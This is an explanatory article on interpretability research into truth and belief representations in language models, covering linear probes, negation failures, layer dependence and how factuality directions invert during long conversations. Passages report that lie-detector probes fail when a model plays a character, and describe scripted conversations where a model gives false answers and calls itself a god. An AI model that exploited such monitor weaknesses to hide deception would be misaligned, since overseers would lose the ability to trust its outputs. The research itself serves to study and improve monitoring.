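# When an internal state fits the role of a belief or goal only on familiar inputs

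## What does it mean for an internal state to fit a role only on some inputs?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between input and output. Some researchers in the field look for internal states that play the role in a model that a belief, a goal or the recognition of a lie plays in a person. They have found many candidates, mostly in large language models (the systems behind chatbots), but a good number of these fit the role on the inputs that led researchers to them and stop fitting it when the topic, phrasing or setting changes. Such a state may be a belief that operates only on some inputs, or it may be something else that resembles a belief on those inputs. Telling the two apart requires an account of what it takes to fit the role.

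### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers. Within a layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then updates the list at each position. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Given the words "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana".

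An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position. In a real model the list has thousands of entries, but the geometry is the same as for a list of two. The activation is a point in a space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of weights for combining the entries.

Researchers look for beliefs in a language model's activations partly because its behaviour is harder to interpret than a person's. Economists can infer people's beliefs by offering bets, since someone who prefers a dollar if P to a dollar if Q presumably thinks P more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the dollar and might not care about it, and that nearly all its behaviour is text. But unlike psychologists studying people, researchers studying a model can inspect every activation, edit it to see what changes downstream, and restart the model from the same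 state as often as they like.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read a property from activations. The probe receives the activation and never the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan alone whether somebody believes a claim. To build a truth probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, store the activation from a chosen layer for each, and fit the probe to recover the labels. Typical statements are "China is bigger than the Vatican" (true) and "Russia is smaller than Hungary" (false), which come from Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The most common kind of probe is linear, and *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gives its formula:

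p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives a probability of 0.5 when z is 0 and about 0.88 when z is 2. The weights w also define a direction in activation space. If the activations for true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Steering means adding or subtracting that direction while the model runs to see how the output changes.

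Logistic regression finds w by adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible across all the training activations. The difference-of-means method involves no fitting. It subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, this method uses only the two class averages. Logistic regression can therefore find a better separation when those averages are a poor guide to it.

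Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why one might prefer the cruder method, the difference of means. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The difference of means recovers the truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out. But when the new data are of the same kind as the training data, they recommend restoring a tilt by correcting for how the entries vary together within each class. The best way to read the same activations therefore depends on whether the new inputs resemble the training data.

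Studies of probes often report AUROC or balanced accuracy, and an example with six statements can illustrate both. Two statements are true, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.4. The other four are false and score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. There are eight pairs of one true and one false statement, and the true statement scores higher in seven of them (0.4 is below 0.7), so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores above every true one, so flipping the sign of the probe's direction would make the ranking perfect.

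Balanced accuracy needs a cut-off. If every score above 0.5 counts as "true", the probe gets one of the two true statements and three of the four false ones right, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.5 and 0.75, which is 0.625. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses the same pattern of hits and misses as its worked example. The probe's plain accuracy is 4/6. A useless probe that called every statement false would have the same plain accuracy, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises the original probe's balanced accuracy to 0.875 and leaves its AUROC unchanged. So a probe may still rank new inputs well when its cut-off is wrong for them, which is a much milder failure than losing the ranking.

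### What a state must do to count as a belief

An activation can separate true from false statements with a high AUROC without being a belief. Friedman and Duede describe the reasoning that researchers tend to follow, often implicitly. Researchers take a candidate state R, list a set F of features that beliefs have, and conclude that R is a belief if it has those features. They use different sets for desires and intentions. Each set is a specification, and a state's role is what it responds to and what it influences when it meets the specification.

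Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief. Accuracy requires the readings of the state to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent, or nearly so, to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and to extend to logical combinations. A method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Uniformity requires one way of reading the state to work across subject matters. A direction that marked truth for cities, but had to have its sign flipped to mark truth for numbers, would fall short because it would need two ways of reading. Use requires the model to rely on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, to produce its output. To test this, they imagine a researcher pushing the activation for "umbrellas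 help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then advises taking a newspaper out into the rain, that is evidence that it was relying on the state.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of the state as belief-like. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report strong accuracy in large models, reliable effects from steering (their evidence for use), and only moderate coherence. They also found truth directions that hold across domains when the training data were diverse. The conditions suit belief, but not all of them apply to other states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to emotion representations and finds the strongest evidence for use, partial support for coherence, and no analogue of accuracy, because an emotion is neither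 true nor false.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can establish even belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. An accepted claim influences what comes next, has to fit with other claims to some extent, and can occur in any domain, so it could meet the four conditions fairly well. Acceptance differs from belief in that it changes with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore conclude that probes are too coarse and that researchers should study behaviour across many contexts. The example gives at least as much support to the more modest claim that no test, whatever its method, can separate belief from acceptance if it holds the stakes fixed.

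The four conditions require a state to be accurate on some set of questions, coherent over some set of rephrasings, uniform across some set of domains, and used on some set of tasks, but they don't fully specify those sets. Herrmann and Levinstein partly specify the set for accuracy by requiring test questions to be settled and unambiguous, which rules out "humans have free will" and most forecasts. But people often most want to know what a model believes about unsettled questions, so a reading often can't be tested on the inputs where they want to rely on it.

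### Approximate realisation

A thermometer might be accurate to within half a degree in a heated house but badly wrong in frost. It measures temperature indoors, which is enough for someone who never takes it outside. The height of the liquid is the internal state, and the printed scale is the way of reading it. If the liquid contracts unevenly in the cold, a different scale might correct the readings, but no scale will work if the liquid freezes solid. In a room kept at exactly 21 degrees, even a thermometer stuck at 21 would seem to work perfectly.

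The same parts make up a claim about a model. Let x be an input, h(x) the model's internal state on that input, and s(x) what the role calls for: for a truth representation, "true" if the statement is true and "false" if it is false. The claim then has three parameters. The range D is a set of inputs together with their weights, the tolerance e is the share of misfit allowed within that range, and the decoder g is the way of reading the state. The state approximately realises the role, over D, within e and under g, if

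Pr[ g(h(x)) ≠ s(x) ] ≤ e, for x drawn from D.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same definition for the widespread idea that models represent features as directions. In their definition, a model represents a feature linearly at a given location over D if some linear decoder keeps the average error on D within a tolerance ε. When error means a wrong label, that average is one minus accuracy. They treat whether the model uses the representation as a separate question, which takes an intervention to settle. The three parameters also apply to that question. A researcher can edit the state, compare the change in output with the change the role requires, and count the misfits over D.

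Their survey also illustrates how much depends on s. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed the same model for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

The claim is incomplete without D. If a state's reading is right on some inputs and wrong on others, its misfit is 0 over a range that contains only the first group and 1 over a range that contains only the second, so without a range there is no fact about whether the misfit stays under e. The misfit also depends on how much weight the range gives each input. For example, a probe might be right on 96% of statements about cities and 50% of statements about animals. If 90% of the range concerns cities and the rest concerns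 animals, the misfit is 8.6% and the probe passes at a tolerance of 10%. With equal shares, the misfit is 27% and the probe fails.

A range of inputs can also be too easy to fit. If it contains only true statements, a state that never varies, like the stuck thermometer, realises truth perfectly. Requiring a fit on every possible input doesn't help either, because the role has no value for most inputs, such as questions, commands and gibberish, which are neither true nor false.

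Lee and colleagues cite a case that predates chatbots. GloVe is a method that assigns a list of numbers to each word, and researchers tested it on analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by adding and subtracting these lists. GloVe reached 75% accuracy on the analogy tests of its day but fell below 30% on a larger collection called BATS. After the BATS result, anyone claiming that "GloVe represents analogies linearly" would have had to specify which analogies they meant.

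Researchers also need to state the decoder, for a similar reason. If they can fit a new decoder to each dataset, a state can pass on every dataset even though no single decoder works on all of them. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, where they trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Linear probes did well when training and test data came from the same dataset and poorly when they did not, so the information was still there, but in a form that a decoder trained on a different dataset could not read.

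Inputs of the same kind as those used to fit a probe or train a model are in-distribution, and inputs of another kind are out-of-distribution. Stacey and colleagues treat this distinction as a scale with five steps, keeping the test sets fixed and moving the training data further away from them. They score how well a probe orders answers by reliability, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. On short answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a simple probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 in-distribution, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, 0.26 after training on one other dataset for the same task, and 0.35 after training on several datasets for different tasks. The same kind of probe on the top layer scored 0.54 in-distribution, then 0.26, −0.12 and −0.14 on the other three steps. The in-distribution scores therefore gave little indication of how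 much worse the top-layer probe would do out-of-distribution. Among the earlier works that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, no two had tested on the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets, so "this probe generalises" meant something different in each. The problem also matters in practice because companies now want probes for live products, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of many turns.

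Once a claim names its range, tolerance and decoder, one can ask where particular readings fail. Truth probes that did well on affirmative sentences failed on sentences with "not", and probes for deception or harm may also fail on some inputs. When a reading fails, the decoder may have misread a state that still plays its role, or the state may have stopped playing that role. It is also unclear whether any amount of training data could rule out a property that differs from truth but agrees with it on every training input. The choice of range, D, could rest on the model's training data, the situations in which people deploy the model, a theory of belief, or the interpreter's convenience, which is part of Herrmann and Levinstein's own case for uniformity. The choice of tolerance needs a basis too. These questions are harder to answer for goals, because training may never have included a situation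 in which two candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

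## How do truth probes fail on statements unlike those they were trained on?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true, because truth affects what text is likely to come next. A writer will probably correct the mistake after "The sun orbits the Earth", but is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun". To look for this record, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the statements from tables. For example, they took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from one row and made a false version using the number 34 from another row.

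Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning how the facts in one topic fit together. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. For Meta's OPT-6.7b, the best layer averaged 71%, with 81% on cities and 61% on animals. Prompting the same model to judge the statements, with three or five solved examples, gave only about 54%, as did a classifier using features from BERT, a separate text model. These results showed some transfer between topics, but few of the statements contained a "not".

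### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who later proposed the four conditions for belief, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, another Meta model. They tested the probes on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Negating a sentence keeps its subject matter and reverses its truth value, so it is about the simplest test of coherence. They ran the test twice. The first time, they trained the probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. The second time, they added the affirmative version of every test sentence, along with negated sentences from one other topic. The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

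| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negations, first test | Negations, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate they proposed was "true and contains no negation". A probe that detected this would label every negated sentence false and score about 50% on them, since roughly half are false. An accuracy of 37% suggests instead a feature whose correlation with truth tends to reverse in negated sentences.

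They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose scores for the two, p₊ and p₋, make this quantity small:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total is zero for a probe that reads truth, but also for one that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. On LLaMA 30b, training consistently produced the second kind of probe, even after a rescaling step meant to prevent it. These probes' scores for each statement and its negation were almost perfectly coherent, but their accuracy was no better than chance.

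Marks and Tegmark suggested that the reversing property might be how closely the things named in a statement are associated. A model could represent the close association between "Beijing" and "China" whether the sentence reads "Beijing is in China" or "Beijing is not in China". Close association would then go with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. The correlation between a text's probability and its truth reverses in the same way. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for their negations.

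If that diagnosis is right, training on statements together with their opposites should help, and in most of Marks and Tegmark's experiments it did. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated Spanish–English translations, so what the probe learned about "not" carried over to another topic. Probes also generalized better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") scored above 95% on translations such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). But in the largest model, difference-of-means probes trained on city statements and their negations did poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

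They also tested whether the model uses these directions, by steering along each one at the end of false translation statements and measuring how far the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model becomes as confident as it is about true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77, or 0.85 with negations in the training data. The corresponding logistic regression directions scored only 0.13 and 0.33, although they classified the translations about equally well. A difference-of-means direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth on most datasets. But truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among these affirmative translations, so they could hardly distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction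 with this test.

### One direction or two

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a geometric explanation of the negation failure. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τG + τpP

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G, a general truth direction, points from false to true in both forms. P, a polarity-sensitive direction, points from false to true among affirmative statements and from true to false among negated ones. Both directions were estimated by least squares from equal numbers of statements on each topic. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones.

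In affirmative statements p is always 1, so G and P only ever appear as the sum G + P, and no amount of affirmative training data can separate them. The difference of means gives 2(G + P). Suppose a probe uses the direction G + P and subtracts the average μ before scoring. Its scores are then

affirmative: τ(G + P)·(G + P) = τ(|G|² + |P|²)

negated: τ(G + P)·(G − P) = τ(|G|² − |P|²)

The first line assumes that G and P are at right angles. The second holds at any angle, because the cross terms cancel. Whether the probe works on negated statements therefore depends only on which of the two directions is longer. In an activation space with just two entries, three cases look like this:

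| G | P | Score of a true affirmative statement | Score of a true negated statement | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | The probe works, with a smaller margin |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | The probe is blind |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 5 | −3 | The probe inverts |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign. In the first row, a true negated statement lies at G − P = (2, −1) and the probe's direction is (2, 1), so the score is 4 − 1 = 3. In the third row, every true negated statement scores −3 and every false one scores 3, which gives an AUROC of 0. With the noise in real activations, the AUROC would fall gradually from 1 through 0.5 to 0 instead of taking only these three values. The first and third rows are identical on affirmative statements, so a test on affirmative statements cannot distinguish a probe that will rank negated statements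 correctly from one that will rank them backwards.

The formula also explains why the remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The P terms then cancel out of the averages, and the difference of means is 2G.

An earlier finding by Marks and Tegmark fits this picture. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they compared the axis separating true from false statements about cities with the axis separating true from false negations of those statements. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles in deeper layers, and aligned in still deeper ones. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the axes are G + P and G − P. If G and P are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the axes is (|G|² − |P|²)/(|G|² + |P|²), which is negative when P is longer, zero when G and P are equally long, and positive when G is longer.

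Bürger and colleagues built a detector on this model. It learns G from a balanced mixture, then a second direction that marks whether a statement is negated, which it uses to adjust its cut-off. On topics left out of training it was 94% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture (95%). It did better on unfamiliar kinds of statement, classifying the "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons with 98% and 99% accuracy, compared with 90% and 92% for logistic regression, whose results varied widely between training runs. True and false comparisons separated along G but not along P, as if they were neither affirmative nor negated, so the formula would need a third value of p, zero, to cover them.

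The detector still made two kinds of error. It misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, because its cut-off was wrong, although G ranked every true city statement above every false one. For statements about where inventors lived, G ranked true and false statements poorly. When Bürger and colleagues removed both G and P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements but failed on other topics, so some of what a single-topic probe detects is specific to that topic.

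The detector also reached 94% on clear-cut lies and honest replies that LLaMA3-8B produced in role-play scenarios. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Bürger co-authored, evaluated eight probes from earlier studies and found that many failed when a model played a character with false beliefs. It called current lie probes "far from reliable".

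### How the result changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues studied each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They also varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Their factual tasks all draw on the same knowledge of where cities are, so a harder task needs more steps but no new facts.

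| Task | What checking the statement involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany |
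| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on new F0 statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, the same probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones from layer 4 to layer 10 (AUROC near 0). In the middle layers, this reversal disappeared and the probes worked well on F1 too.

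Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, P accounted for about 0.38 of it and G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, P was shrinking and G had overtaken it. If the data are balanced and the directions are at right angles, Bürger's formula makes these shares proportional to |P|² and |G|². The difference |G|² − |P|² is then proportional to −0.28 at layer 7 and to roughly zero at layer 12, so a probe fitted to affirmative statements should get negated statements backwards at layer 7 and barely separate true ones from false ones at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth. The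 formula is also incomplete even where it works best, since about half of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and a third at layer 12 lay along neither direction.

Depth can't fully explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, where probes should transfer well on this account, and accuracy still fell below 50%. Their model was older and their probes were neural networks instead of linear ones, and either difference could have affected the result.

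Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the model matters more than the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negations of the same facts, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, the probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement, but less well to the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and TriviaQA. These results are the best evidence that affirmative training data can be enough in a capable model. But Bao and colleagues counted a probe as generalising to a topic if its AUROC on the negated statements exceeded 0.5. In Bürger's terms, that only requires G to be longer than P. A probe that ranked 55% of true-false pairs correctly would pass, despite being too inaccurate to rely on for catching false statements.

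Models have trouble with negation in their outputs too. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and to its negation in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They traced many of these errors to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer but sometimes does so too weakly. If a model partly ignores a "not", a probe reading that seems to ignore it may accurately reflect what the model is doing.

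### Harder statements and added instructions

Poulis and colleagues' harder tasks caused probe failures that changing the layer did not fix. Probes could read truth from early to middle layers for F0 to F3, but only from much later layers for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 did well on F1 and F2 but much worse on F4 and F5. Training on a more demanding task didn't help much. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 itself reached 0.82. In tests with lists of intermediate length, performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three and barely changed after that. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting.

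A probe trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the geographical statements of F0 to F2, but a probe trained on two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. Oddly, transfer to another subject was easier than transfer to one more step in the same subject, which counts against defining the range of a truth probe by a list of topics. The cause of the failures on harder statements is less clear, because those statements are also longer and Poulis and colleagues did not record whether the models could judge them correctly when asked. An AUROC of 0.82 on F4 shows that the activations carry some information about the right answer, but the model may have worked out the count only some of the time.

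The text around a statement also affected the truth direction. One prompt contained only the statement. Another put "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the truth directions from these two prompts were almost at right angles, although the facts were identical. Directions from differently worded questions were close to one another. Adding a question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. The average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose to 1.0 for probes trained on one-step sums and to 0.96 for probes trained on two-step sums, which had transferred only weakly without a question.

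Poulis and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for this change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. When they kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the directions again resembled those from bare statements. Replacing the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright") while keeping "Answer:" shifted the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. The full effect seems to need both a question and a cue to answer it. One interpretation is that a model represents truth differently when it is about to give a verdict than when it is only reading. If so, a probe trained on bare statements may miss the state the model relies on when answering a question.

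Azizian and others report a similar separation in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which studies probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. A probe at right angles to the direction needed for a new task will tend to do no better than chance on that task, like the blind probe in the middle row of the table above. In 2026, Ying and others proposed a middle position, the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, in which some truth directions are more general than others.

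### Typos, word order and translation

These transfer tests all train a probe on one set of statements and test it on another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained and tested their probes on the same altered statements, so if a probe still does badly, the activations themselves no longer separate true from false in a form that this kind of probe can learn. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's.

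To put the alterations on one scale, they measured how unusual each altered dataset looked to the model. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives token uᵢ after the preceding tokens. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/10, for example, the perplexity would be 10. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity correlated closely with how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

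On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their ability to separate true statements from false ones declined as the statements were altered and perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46. Separation based on the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" when prompted declined faster, with a slope of −0.64. The decline was just as steep on benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so missing knowledge does not explain it. Some of the decline may come from the alterations themselves, since a typo in an obscure city's name can remove information needed to judge the statement.

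Larger models did not do better. The non-linear probe's slope was steepest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53), and nearly flat for Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). Marks and Tegmark had found the opposite trend with size, but their statements were all cleanly written and differed from one another in topic and logical form. A larger model may represent truth more uniformly across subjects and still fail to represent it reliably in messy text.

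Negation did not hurt the non-linear probe's performance in this design. Haller and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's result reflects how the probes were trained and that the model's representation of negated statements is sound. Translation hurt performance more than perplexity would predict, since the translated statements had no higher perplexity than the original English ones. Bürger and colleagues' detector, trained only on English statements, lost just a few percentage points on German ones. The two studies used different languages and models, and they also prepared their translations differently. A native speaker on Bürger's team checked every German sentence, while Haller and colleagues used a machine-translation model, whose errors could have made some true statements false.

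## Does a direction keep its meaning in a long conversation, in role-play or in another model?

Typos and translations alter the statement that a probe has to judge, while a conversation changes only the text before it. That earlier text should not affect whether a statement such as "sound can travel through a vacuum" is true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes the activations.

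### A factuality direction over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assembled yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The right answer was "yes" as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including one it would never give. They then trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, using 90% of the questions, each asked without any earlier conversation.

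To summarise the results, they added up a margin over all the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 4 and the non-factual one scores −3, the question contributes the difference, 7. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe ranks the non-factual answer higher. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change their difference, so a misplaced cut-off alone cannot make the margin negative.

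The first conversation had only three exchanges. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the script then had the model answer two questions wrongly. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also inverted. The model's behaviour inverted too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model treats as the right one to give, which is normally the factual answer for a chatbot trained to answer factually.

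They therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the questions in the training data, much as Bürger and colleagues had balanced affirmative and negated statements. They also chose the layer that did best across all the contexts, including the test conversations. The new direction was robust to opposite day, but it still inverted in two longer conversations. One, from an earlier publication, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both scripts as if it had.

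In both cases the margin on generic questions held up fairly well, while the margin on questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's answers followed the same pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
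| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The scoring counts a denial of conscious experience as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The questions about chakras are less open to that objection, and they produced the more extreme result.

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each part. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved part of the way back. Openly framed fiction had much less effect than these conversations. The representations barely changed when the model wrote a requested story about a civilisation inside the sun.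 They changed somewhat more with a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. The topic alone therefore does not explain the effect, and it seems to matter whether the model appears to have made the claims itself.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma also flipped, though less strongly, and the 4-billion-parameter one hardly changed. Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, was less robust than logistic regression. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic facts. These results come from a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

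Steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to activations from just before the answer to predict whether the answer was "yes". Pushing along this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no prior conversation, but "no" more often after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the push still produced more "yes" answers, even though the factuality direction had inverted there. The two directions come from different positions in the text, so the steering result does not show that the factuality direction influences answers.

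### What a flip could mean

These flips have at least three possible explanations. The model may still represent the chakra claims as false, but in a form the probe cannot detect. The model may have changed its belief. Or the direction may always have tracked what the current character would assert, which for an ordinary assistant is usually the truth. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards role-play as the explanation, partly because the margin swung so quickly in the scripted argument.

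If the conversation had changed the model's whole representation of truth so that the probe no longer worked, the probe should have misclassified generic facts too. It still classified most of them correctly, so any loss must be specific to the topic. Fitting a new probe to the chakra questions would be inconclusive, because reversing the sign of an inverted probe can make it look accurate. A better test would train a single probe on many conversations about different topics and then apply it to a new conversation. If that probe classified the chakra claims as false while the model was affirming them, the old probe had missed something the model still represented.

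A change of belief is harder to test for, because beliefs are supposed to respond to earlier text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how truth directions respond to premises. One example is the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and each is labelled "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. The researchers then applied the probe to a proposed answer. Supporting premises raised the probe's reading and contradicting ones lowered it, even when the researchers had fitted the direction without any premises.

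Calling a premise incorrect helps show whether a model's use of context depends on how the text labels the premise or on the model's own assessment of it. Suppose the reading for an answer is 0.5 on its own and 0.9 after a supporting premise. If the model follows the text's label, the reading should be 0.5 or lower once the text calls the premise incorrect. If the model uses its own assessment, the reading should stay at 0.9. Schouten and colleagues measure the error from each pattern as a share of the premise's original effect, here 0.4. A reading of 0.5 has an error of 0 on the first pattern and 1 on the second, while a reading of 0.9 has an error of 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

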